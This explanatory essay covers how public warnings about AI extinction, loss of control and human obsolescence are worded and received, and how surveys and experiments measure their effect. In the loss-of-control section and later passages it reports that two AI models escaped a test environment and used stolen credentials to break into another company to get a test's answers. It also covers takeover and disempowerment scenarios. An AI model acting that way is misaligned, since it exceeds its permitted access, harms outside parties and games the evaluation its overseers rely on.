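# Public warnings that AI threatens humanity: how they are worded, who resists them and what they change

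## What the warnings claim and how their effect is measured

Since the mid-2010s, scientists, heads of technology companies and campaigners have told the public that artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity, escape human control or leave people without any role that matters. Most of them are warning about superintelligence, meaning future systems that would outperform people at nearly every mental task. Psychologists, pollsters and campaign groups have studied who believes the warnings, who worries and who acts on them. People's reactions to a warning don't show whether it is true, and someone who rejects one may have thought about it carefully.

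### Extinction, loss of control and obsolescence

Public discussion of AI often groups together outcomes that could occur separately. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The copy on the Longterm Wiki contains four questions in a row, about machines spreading propaganda, automating all jobs, nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and losing control of civilization. Agreeing with the concern about propaganda is quite different from agreeing with the concern about losing control of civilization.

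An extinction warning is a public statement that AI could kill everyone or nearly everyone. For example, an AI system with access to a biological laboratory could design and release a lethal virus to stop people from switching the system off. In that case, people would die because they had lost control of the system, but AI could also cause extinction under human control. A terrorist group could design the same virus using a system that followed every instruction.

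Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes in ways people cannot stop. A limited, temporary incident resembling this came to light in July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that two models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The purpose of the break-in was to get the answers to the cybersecurity test on which OpenAI was evaluating the models. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, so it does not fully meet the definition, and full loss of control is still hypothetical. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by an international group of scientists, covers scenarios in which, as ASIS International summarised them, at least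 one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control could be very expensive.

Human obsolescence is the condition in which people are no longer needed for work, decisions or power because AI does these better or more cheaply. It can happen without anyone dying or any machine disobeying. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, describes one route, in which the share of national income that goes to human labour falls towards zero while people live well from investments, government redistribution or a universal basic income. AI systems meanwhile make a growing share of economic decisions, and the economy looks healthy by the usual measures even as it serves ends that people did not choose. For example, a town's residents might live comfortably on a monthly payment while AI runs the shops, the bank and the council, and nobody remembers how to change the way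 they are run.

The last two outcomes overlap, since the residents of that town have also lost control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, distinguishes them by pace, with older accounts describing a sudden loss of human control and newer ones a slow erosion of human influence. It also points out that in one gradual scenario people hand over decisions without ever challenging the systems that take them on, which is a strong assumption about how people behave.

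The term "existential risk" covers human extinction and any other permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. A person can therefore think AI is quite likely to cause such a loss but find extinction far-fetched.

Immediate harms, by contrast, are already occurring or close at hand, and include job loss, bias, misinformation and harm to children. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists misleading medical advice among the present failures identified in the 2026 review, and a patient who follows a chatbot's wrong advice has suffered an immediate harm. Another example from the same review, reported in heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, is falling demand for beginners in creative professions. Job loss would become obsolescence only if it were permanent and left no use for anyone's work, so an illustrator who loses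 her commissions this year has suffered an immediate harm.

Writers do not keep to these boundaries. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, director Dan Hendrycks listed disempowerment among the "immediate AI risks", alongside misinformation. Two years later, Kulveit and colleagues used the same word for an existential risk.

### The main warnings, 2015 to 2026

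In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, released an open letter titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015). Galef (2015) announced it on the institute's website in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The signatories, who number more than 11,000, asked for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and on avoiding its pitfalls.

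The extinction statement came out on 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter. In its single sentence, the signatories called mitigating the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

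*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), published by Little, Brown and Company on 16 September 2025, argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has studied the problem for more than twenty years. That autumn the Future of Life Institute also gathered signatures for a statement asking governments to prohibit superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The statement now has more than 134,000 signatures. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a separate declaration, about the replacement of humans in ever more roles.

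On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the United States government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. In the text reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they said they feared that AI capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control them, which makes the statement a warning about loss of control.

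On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He wrote on social media that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reported that the post had 24 million views within two days. Others in the field backed him. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted the researcher Paul Christiano, who had signed the 2015 letter as a graduate student. Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which is a different outcome from the extinction in the headline.

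Later that month Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly and listed losing control, misuse and economic disruption as separate risks. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the sequel on 2 December in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### Believing, worrying, ranking and acting

Anyone who writes a warning chooses a frame, meaning which aspect of an issue to emphasize and how to word it. A journalist could present the Hugging Face break-in as a burglary, as one company's carelessness or as an early sign of machines that nobody can stop, and each version may leave readers worried about something different. Amodei rejected the idea that it was one company's failure and argued that a more capable group of AI agents, equally out of line with its makers' intentions, could have done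 catastrophic damage.

A warning's effect on the reader has four parts, and much confusion about public opinion on AI comes from measuring one part and reporting another.

Belief is accepting that the warning is true, or at least that it might be. It comes in degrees, and some people state theirs as a number nicknamed P(doom), the probability they give to AI leading to an existential catastrophe. Poll answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Someone who puts the chance at 10 percent can honestly answer "no" when asked whether AI will end humanity and "yes" when asked whether it could.

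A person may believe in a danger but feel little worry because it seems remote, or think it improbable and still worry a lot. Researchers usually measure worry as concern, meaning how worried people say they are when asked directly about a risk.

Ranking is where a person places the issue among all the problems competing for attention. The usual term for this is salience. It is easy to mistake for concern, and an invented example shows why the two differ. A pollster asks a nurse two questions:

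1. How worried are you that AI could get out of human control: not at all, a little, somewhat or very?
2. Put these five problems in order of importance: the cost of living, health care, crime, housing, AI.

She can answer "very" to the question about worry and still put AI last in the list without contradicting herself. On a scale from 0 to 100, she might rate her worry about the cost of living at 95, health care at 93, crime at 90, housing at 88 and AI at 85. A calmer neighbour might give AI 30 and everything else 20 or less, so he would rank AI first while worrying about it far less than she does.

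Suppose a warning raises the nurse's figure for AI from 85 to 87. She is more concerned about AI, but it is still last. A poll of a thousand people like her would find that all of them are very worried about AI and that none of them considers it the country's main problem. Both results would be correct, because a person can be very worried about any number of problems but can rank only one first.

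Action is what people do, such as signing a petition, donating, voting, writing to a representative or giving up a product. Asking people whether they would sign a petition measures intention, while offering them a real petition and counting the signatures measures behaviour. Whether worry leads to action depends partly on efficacy, the belief that something can be done about a threat and that one can do it oneself. A mother who worries about her son's chatbot can take away his phone, but she has no such simple response to a superintelligence being built in another country, so she may not act on that worry even if it is just as strong.

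People do not always go through the four in order. Some sign a petition because a friend asked them to, without being very worried, and people who have ranked a problem first for years may never act on it. A study that finds a change in one of the four therefore does not show that the others changed.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Close reading of the warnings shows what their writers claimed, which outcome they named and what remedy they asked for, but not what readers took away. A signature also doesn't show how frightened the signer was. The wording of the 2015 letter was broad enough for both Eliezer Yudkowsky and Yann LeCun to sign. LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, is now among the best-known sceptics of the idea that superintelligent machines would turn against people.

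In laboratory studies, psychologists try to isolate a single reaction. They might ask half of their participants to write about their own death and the other half to write about a dull topic, then compare how the two groups respond to something threatening. Thinking about death puts the first group in a state called mortality salience, which is unrelated to issue salience, or how highly people rank an issue. Such studies can show that a defensive reaction exists and under which conditions it appears. Most of them did not use AI warnings, though, so their findings may not apply to AI.

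Randomised experiments on AI warnings assign people by chance to read either a warning or a comparison text, then ask everyone the same questions. Because chance decides who reads what, the only systematic difference between the groups is the text, so the difference between their average answers estimates the warning's effect. If 1,000 people read an extinction warning and 1,000 read an article about gardening, and 52 percent of the first group and 47 percent of the second then call themselves very worried about AI, the estimated effect is 5 percentage points. With groups of this size, the margin of error is about 4.4 points, so the data are compatible with a true effect anywhere from about 0.6 to 9.4 points.

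The question an experiment answers depends on what the comparison group reads. If that group reads about gardening, the researcher learns whether the warning has more effect than no warning. To learn whether talk of extinction raises more concern than talk of jobs, the researcher has to give the comparison group a warning about jobs. Testing the distraction hypothesis, the claim that extinction warnings draw concern away from immediate harms, requires asking both groups about those harms too. Even a well-designed experiment usually measures people's responses minutes after they read a text they would not have chosen, and the effect may be gone within a week.

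Campaigners choosing among twenty messages often compare them directly. In maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, each person sees several different sets of a few messages and picks the most and least compelling in each. A simple score subtracts the "least" picks from the "most" picks and divides by the number of times the message appeared. A message that appeared 400 times, with 160 "most" picks and 40 "least" picks, scores 0.3. The method ranks messages in fine detail, but it has no comparison group that saw no message. The winner may be only the best of a weak list, or a favourite of people who already agreed with it. People may also find a message compelling without becoming more concerned.

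Unlike the other methods, surveys and interviews that ask people why they disagree show what their objections are. A stated reason is not always the cause of an opinion, since someone may have picked up the opinion from a friend and found the argument later, but the argument still deserves an answer on its merits. For example, a person who says that company heads profit from making their products sound powerful is questioning whether their warnings are reliable. A researcher would have to show that the person is avoiding the subject before calling this denial.

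Polls question a sample chosen to resemble a whole population, so they are the best guide to how common an answer is. Their results depend on wording. When the Center for AI Safety released the 2023 extinction statement, it cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future, and a respondent could agree with that while thinking only of obsolescence, not extinction. Pollsters can track change by repeating a question, but they can seldom explain it. The Hugging Face break-in, the employees' statement, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay all fell within about ten weeks of 2026. A pollster who found more worry in October than in June could not tell which of them had raised it, or whether the warnings had added to the worry caused by news of the break-in.

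## How public figures word the warning

Readers must accept many more assumptions to agree with some warnings about AI than with others. Writers also differ in what they want readers to do next, and many never say what that is.

### One sentence that many people can sign

In 2023 David Krueger, then an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested that a single sentence would win wider agreement than another open letter. The Center for AI Safety took up his idea and collected signatures for a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority alongside other societal-scale ...".

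Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, deliberately kept its statement on extinction risk short. Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that Hendrycks wanted to unite experts who disagree about particular risks and remedies. He thought a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would dilute the message.

In the preface to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), the organisers wrote that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they hoped to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared it. Common knowledge exists when people hold a view and also know that others hold it. A researcher who fears extinction may keep quiet because she thinks her colleagues would laugh, and they may keep quiet for the same reason. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave common knowledge as his reason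 for signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The 2023 statement was therefore aimed partly at the industry itself, although Hendrycks also told Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

To agree with the sentence, a person only has to think that AI could conceivably cause extinction and that the possibility deserves serious effort. Hendrycks has put the probability of an AI catastrophe above 80 percent, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said only that it is above zero, yet both signed. The sentence doesn't specify when or how AI might cause extinction, or what should be done to prevent it. It calls for "mitigating" the risk without naming who should do so, which lets companies, governments and individuals each assume that the work belongs to someone else.

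Within days, a professor of AI objected in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* that the signatories had described no concrete scenario and had left people with a "generic sense of alarm". Of the eight categories of risk on the Center's website, the professor thought only one, the use of AI as a weapon, clearly led to extinction, and even its main example was chemical weapons, which treaties already ban. This is a fair objection to the sentence, because although several signatories had described mechanisms at length elsewhere, people who read the warning in a headline didn't see them.

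### Pandemics and nuclear war

The signatories, including Hinton, placed AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war as a priority, but did not write that the danger was as large or as likely. The claim was stronger in the Center for AI Safety's press release, headed "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and in Roose's article, which described the risk as "on a par with" the other two.

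Hendrycks used pandemics, citing COVID-19, to show that a danger can be real before the public notices it. He cited nuclear war as a case of successful cooperation between governments, and he wanted AI scientists to have the conversations that physicists had before the atomic bomb existed. The nuclear comparison also suggests a remedy, since governments already have arms treaties, inspectors and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A week before the statement appeared, Altman and two colleagues had proposed a similar agency for AI.

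The comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons is weaker in other respects. Pandemics have killed millions of people and atomic bombs have destroyed two cities, whereas extinction by AI has no precedent. A government can give up a warhead without taking away anything its citizens use, but slowing AI delays medicines and software that people want.

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, compared AI that builds better AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", in which each splitting atom sets off others and the process speeds itself up. He worried that AI progress could accelerate in the same way, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Anyone who accepts his comparison will want to act before the reaction starts. Laura Weidinger of Google compared AI to electricity, which most people are glad to have, and concluded only that companies should introduce AI with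 more care.

The history of the atomic bomb can discourage people who warn about AI as well as inspire them. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues signed a petition urging President Truman to hold back from using the bomb, but the petition never reached him. Mowshowitz writes a widely read newsletter on AI, and a commenter on his article about the 2026 letter pointed out that the physicists had built the weapon and still had little say over it.

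### Putting a number on doom

Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Hinton gives 10 to 20 percent, but says his own impression is above 50 percent before he allows for colleagues who disagree. Krueger puts the likelihood in words. He considers human extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course, according to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*

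P(doom) figures are judgements, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate them. Two people who both answer "20 percent" may have different outcomes, periods and assumptions in mind. In 2023 Christiano gave two figures that a journalist could honestly report as his P(doom): roughly a 50 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about a 20 percent chance that most or all people would die.

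Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute, puts the risk to humanity at 50 percent if someone creates superintelligence. A person who agreed with him about that risk, but saw only a 40 percent chance that anyone would ever create superintelligence, would put the overall probability at 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent, leaving aside dangers from weaker AI.

Campaigners face a similar choice when they quote surveys. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave an average probability of 14.4 percent to extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, within a hundred years. The median answer was 5 percent, so half of them gave 5 percent or less. Both figures are correct, but the average is nearly three times the median because some very high answers pulled it up.

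A probability alone gives listeners nothing to do, and it can sound like a weather forecast, as though human choices made no difference. Krueger avoids this by stating his condition. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, turns the numbers into a demand by comparing AI to a bridge. He wrote in July 2026 that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilization is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent, and that if engineers disagreed in that way about a bridge, "it'd be closed immediately". The argument works even for people who believe the lowest estimate, but it assumes that somebody has the authority to close the bridge, and nobody has that authority over AI.

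### The claim that everyone will die

In an essay for *Time* in March 2023, Soares's co-author Yudkowsky wrote that the most likely result of building superintelligence under present circumstances was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". When a reporter at the White House asked whether that worry was crazy, the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, laughed. Krueger (2023) replied in *Facing AI extinction* that the worry was unfortunately not crazy. When reporters asked Jean-Pierre about the extinction statement a few weeks later, she replied soberly that AI was a very powerful technology whose risks the country had to reduce. The heads of three leading AI companies had signed the statement, so her change in tone may have had more to do with who signed it than with its wording.

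Yudkowsky and Soares dropped "most likely" from the title of their 2025 book. What remains is a condition, since everyone dies only if somebody builds superintelligence, and no probability at all. A reader has to accept a whole chain of claims to agree with it:

1. Developers cannot reliably give such a system the goals they want it to have.
2. A system with other goals would have reason to get rid of people or to use up what they need to live.
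3. It would be able to do so, whatever people did to defend themselves.
4. Nobody would get a second attempt.

Someone who doubts one of these steps has to reject the title as worded, even if he thinks the danger is grave. The extinction statement put off few people in this way because its signatories claimed so little.

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree that nobody may build superintelligence and to enforce the agreement. They ask readers to contact their representatives and to pledge to march in Washington once 100,000 others have pledged too. Most of the other warnings give ordinary people much less to do. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves out the many researchers who consider the danger serious but far from certain, and the benefits that a ban would delay.

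### Speaking from the inside

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk more freely about the harm AI might do. He also described changing his mind, which is persuasive because people rarely give up a comfortable opinion without a reason. *Extinction from AI*, a collection of expert quotations from the campaign group ControlAI, includes his remark that he had long expected machines to overtake people in 30 to 50 years, "but now I think it may only be a few years".

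Audiences tend to trust a speaker who is giving something up. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, put shares worth about 1.7 million dollars at risk by refusing to sign an exit agreement that forbade him to criticise the company. Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic. Such sacrifices are good evidence that the speaker is sincere, though the speaker may still be wrong.

Only part of what insiders tell the public depends on inside knowledge. An employee who describes how a model broke out of its test environment is reporting an event that outsiders could not have seen. If she then predicts that AI will kill everyone by 2030, she is relying largely on arguments that anyone can read. Her job should still add some weight to the prediction, because she may have used unreleased models, but it should add more to the report.

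*Pacing the Frontier* is testimony from a larger group of insiders, and who signed it matters more than how it is worded. On the day it appeared, the commentator Andrew Trask compared the signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn, and Mowshowitz published the result: 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's. Those headcounts include people who have nothing to do with research, and signatures were still coming in, so the low percentages don't show that everyone else disagreed.

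Company heads who sign such statements stay in their posts. Roose remarked that it was odd for executives to warn about a technology they were "furiously racing to build", and some listeners suspect a commercial motive. Insider testimony rarely includes anything for the audience to do, and people outside the company cannot follow Coxon's example by resigning.

### Tigers, chickens and toddlers

Hinton explains the danger to general audiences mostly through comparisons with animals and children. In a television interview in 2025 he compared humanity to the owner of a very cute tiger cub, who should worry unless he can be sure it won't want to kill him when it grows up. That summer he told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that anyone who wonders what life is like for a species that isn't the most intelligent should ask a chicken. In August, at a conference in Las Vegas, he said that AI systems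 might control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets.

These comparisons rest on different beliefs about the danger. The tiger cub becomes more dangerous while its owner enjoys it, and the obvious remedy is to give it away. The chicken is in danger even though farmers bear it no malice, and it has no remedy. The bribed toddler loses control without noticing and enjoys it. All three comparisons leave out that people design AI systems and can study them, whereas chickens had no influence on how humans developed.

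Hinton himself gave an example of a less intelligent being controlling a far more intelligent one. A baby largely controls its mother because she cares about it. He concluded that developers should try to give AI something like maternal instincts. Mothers got those instincts from evolution, and Hinton admitted that he did not know how engineers could give them to a machine.

Amodei prefers political images. In a January 2026 essay, he described AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase that Quartz counted twelve times in the text. Readers who imagine a new foreign power will think of spies, armies and negotiations, and will tend to assume that the systems act together as a nation does. In the same essay, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, he called the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". This wording implies that the passage can go well or badly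 but cannot be avoided, whereas the "if" in Yudkowsky and Soares's title allows for a future in which nobody builds such AI.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* uses a scene from *The Lord of the Rings* to illustrate how slowly government moves. It opens with two hobbits trying to rouse Treebeard, a walking, talking tree who needs a whole day to greet another tree, while an army cuts down his forest. The story leaves little doubt that government has to hurry, but it gives legislators less guidance on what to pass.

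### Asking for time

People who ask for slower AI development have used different words. The signatories of the March 2023 letter asked for a six-month "pause" in training the largest models. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's signatories called for a "prohibition" on superintelligence. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* quotes that call and the earlier appeals. The employees who wrote in July 2026 used the word "pace" and said that society "may need the option to buy time".

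Fortune (2026) called the language careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the writers had the regulatory climate in mind. The gravest fear in the text is losing control, and the word "extinction" does not appear.

Mowshowitz thinks the writers left the wording vague deliberately and were right to do so. Any employee who wanted governments to be ready to act could sign, whatever he thought the danger was and whether or not he wanted them to act now. The signatories disagreed about slowing down. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, a colleague, said he did not know whether or when anyone would need to slow down. Another colleague, who posts as viemccoy, was "not in favor of stopping".

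In September Amodei went further and asked for a slowdown, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors (recursive self-improvement), and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This warning is unusually concrete because it gives a mechanism, a timeframe and a cost, but the harm it describes falls well short of human extinction.

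He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, he argued, and studying them for that purpose would have been like investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are worth studying, so extra time now has a use. His plan has three parts:

- Companies give independent evaluators continuing access to their work, much as employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
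- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Companies and governments would carry out all of this. Amodei wrote that society must have a say and would need time to deliberate, but he didn't tell his readers how to take part. The employees' letter didn't either, so some supporters circulated a model email that Americans could send to their representatives. They advised people not to worry about the framing, because a congressional staffer would probably just record one more message in favour of regulating AI.

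### Obsolescence as a separate warning

The philosopher Günther Anders was writing about human obsolescence before anyone had built a chatbot. He published the first volume of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (*The Obsolescence of Man*) in 1956. In it he describes visiting an exhibition of machines in 1942 in California, where he was living as a Jewish refugee from Germany. His companion lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back. Anders decided that the man was ashamed of his clumsy body, which nobody had designed, beside such perfect products, and he called the feeling "Promethean shame". Nobody in the story loses a job or is harmed. The same volume has a separate essay on the atomic bomb and people's failure to fear their own extinction, so Anders was already treating obsolescence and extinction as separate subjects. In the second volume, published in 1980, he added work to the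 things that technology was making obsolete.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari moved the argument from shame to politics. In *Homo Deus*, published in English in 2016, he warned of a "useless class" of unemployable people. He argued that governments in the age of mass armies and factories looked after ordinary people's health and education partly because they needed soldiers and workers. That reason, he argued, would disappear once machines fought and worked better than people. People who were no longer needed could then lose influence even if they were well fed.

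In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues named this idea gradual disempowerment and extended it beyond work. They argued that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they depended on people to produce, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI takes over these roles, they argued, that dependence weakens, and people's loss of influence in one area worsens their losses in the others. For example, companies that no longer need human workers could spend their profits on lobbying for laws that leave people even less room.

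Extinction warnings describe a threat to everyone at once, while obsolescence warnings describe a change that affects some people before others. A translator with no clients can already recognise herself in an obsolescence warning. But she may like parts of the future it describes, since many people would gladly work less, so the writer has to persuade her that a comfortable life without influence is a loss.

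The two dangers also move at different speeds and call for different remedies. Obsolescence happens gradually, with no single event to alert people, and each step may look like an ordinary business decision. A treaty covering a few companies with enormous data centres might prevent them from building a superintelligence, but it would do little to stop millions of employers from replacing workers to save money. Kulveit and colleagues proposed measuring how much influence people still have, limiting how much AI systems can accumulate and strengthening human control over institutions. One person can't do any of this alone, but a town could decide to keep people on its planning committee.

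Pensioners complicate this argument. Most do no paid work and fight in no wars, yet politicians work hard to win their support, which suggests that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Defenders of the obsolescence warning can reply that pensioners live among working people who expect to grow old themselves, and that voting rights have not yet been tested in a country where hardly anyone works.

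### How blunt to be

MIRI spent most of its existence on technical research. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication first, because it no longer expected researchers to solve the problem in time. A few months later it said it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI.

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares argued for speaking plainly. He had noticed that listeners react to how a speaker seems to feel about his own claim, because "humans are very good at picking up on your social cues". If the speaker is embarrassed to say that AI could kill everyone, the listener concludes that the idea is embarrassing. Soares suspected that many people who work on AI policy mistake their own discomfort for evidence that the audience would react badly. He also thought that listeners become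 suspicious when a speaker talks about lesser worries instead of the main one. A critic of the essay agreed about the embarrassment but thought it a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when it isn't obvious to the audience. The critic argued that a speaker who stays relaxed when people disagree lets them voice their real objections.

Soares criticized the July 2026 letter clause by clause. He objected to "emerging risks" because ordinary readers would think of current security problems, while some signatories had in mind machines that crowd out humanity. He thought "security measures" made the danger sound manageable by normal means. He would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agreed that this was better and that people ought to be able to say it, but he believed the word "stop" would have lost the letter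 many signatures. He thought the letter was as explicit as it could be without losing names. Soares wanted it to tell the public how bad things are, while Mowshowitz wanted it to win over the White House. One of Mowshowitz's readers, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, supported him on this point, saying that politicians know they cannot judge the subject themselves and that a credible list of names gives them cover to act.

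Amodei dislikes blunt language for another reason. In his January 2026 essay, SiliconANGLE reported, he argued that the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 had often used exaggerated language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". But he also wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023.

Other campaigners would start with nearer harms, such as children's chatbots, lost jobs or the water and electricity that data centres use, and leave extinction for later. They argue that a moving story needs somebody to rescue, and that listeners have no part to play in one where everyone dies. Concern about a near harm can also lead to wider rules. In Britain, public anger over the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen a stream of posts about self-harm and suicide, helped to bring about the Online Safety Act, and regulators have since kept adding to the duties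 it places on companies. If AI laws developed in the same way, the testing, incident reporting and independent oversight that Parliament introduced to protect children could later apply to the most powerful systems.

This is the least certain part of the case, because a law on chatbots for teenagers might never affect how a company trains its most dangerous model. Soares's point about suspicion also applies here, because people may notice if a campaigner talks about jobs but is mainly worried about extinction. The best wording may also depend on who is listening. In Britain, a three-person team at ControlAI talked to politicians about extinction and persuaded more than a hundred of them, from several parties, to back AI safety measures in public. When the campaign group PauseAI held its largest protest until then, in London in February 2026, about 300 people came, while a petition against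 a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project.

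## Psychological experiments on fear, death and avoidance

Some people who fear extinction think extinction warnings are a poor way to reach the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, accept that AI could kill everyone and want governments to act. They believe that governments will not act without pressure from a large part of the public, and that years of prominent warnings have failed to create that pressure. Even after the pause letter and the 2023 extinction statement, few people searched the internet for "AI extinction".

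### Three proposed barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why people resist warnings about AI. People avoid reminders of death, so a message such as "everyone dies" makes them defensive. They underestimate exponential growth, so stories of AI rapidly improving itself seem unrealistic. They also engage poorly with anything unconnected to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

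If this is right, better wording and more publicity will not help much, because much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging" with the message. Campaigners would do better to talk about jobs and children. The argument also implies that anyone who hears the warning and is unconcerned is protecting himself or miscalculating.

The paper includes a comparison of 18 messages in which existential risk ranked last of six themes, but the ranking cannot show which of the three barriers, if any, caused this. The paper relies on older research about other subjects to support the barriers, and it cites no experiment that tested any of them on a warning about AI.

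### Reminders of death

The claim about death comes from terror management theory, which Greenberg and colleagues proposed in 1986. The theory has three steps:

1. People know that they will die, and this knowledge could fill them with terror.
2. They protect themselves through culture. A religion, a nation or a moral code gives life a purpose beyond survival, and people gain self-esteem by living up to it.
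3. A reminder of death makes people need that protection more, so they cling to their beliefs and judge critics of those beliefs more harshly. Psychologists call this worldview defence.

According to the theory, people argue against the information or push it out of their minds while thoughts of death are fresh. Once the thoughts have faded, they turn to defending their culture and their self-esteem.

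Most experiments test the later reaction. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes the usual procedure. In a writing exercise, some participants write about death, which induces mortality salience. Everyone then spends some time on an unrelated task before rating an essay that praises or criticises their country. The theory predicts that people who wrote about death will rate the patriotic essay more favourably.

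Hundreds of published studies report effects of this kind. In 2010 Burke and colleagues pooled the published experiments and found an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If people rated essays from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of 0.8 would move the average rating by 16 points, which is large for a short writing exercise.

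*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) repeated a 1994 study by Greenberg and colleagues, in which Americans who had reflected on their own death showed a stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one. Twenty-one laboratories in the United States collected data from more than 2,200 people. About half of the laboratories, chosen at random, had to design their own version from the published article without expert advice. The others followed a procedure that included advice and informal tips from several of the original researchers.

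Klein and colleagues tried to test whether expert advice makes a replication more likely to succeed, but they could not tell because neither group of laboratories reproduced the effect. The pooled estimate was 0.07 standard deviations, or 1.4 points on the imaginary 100-point scale, with a 95 percent interval from −0.03 to 0.17. Even the top of that interval is about a fifth of the earlier average.

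Treger and colleagues also reported a set of failed replications, and *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* describes two more, with 101 people in a Norwegian laboratory and 784 Americans online. Statisticians reanalysed the Many Labs 4 data many times, varying which studies they included and what they assumed beforehand about the mortality salience effect. According to Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, most of these analyses gave evidence against the effect.

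Hundreds of studies can support a false conclusion if most of them are small. The first experiment on the theory had only 32 participants, and some later ones had as few as 17. With so few people, chance alone produces some very large differences, and journals prefer to publish those.

Klein and colleagues did not rule out the effect. They collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, and at least one of the original authors said they would not have run the study then. Americans' feelings about patriotic essays may well have been unusual that year. Klein and colleagues thought the theory now needed a convincing demonstration in which researchers fix their predictions and analyses in advance.

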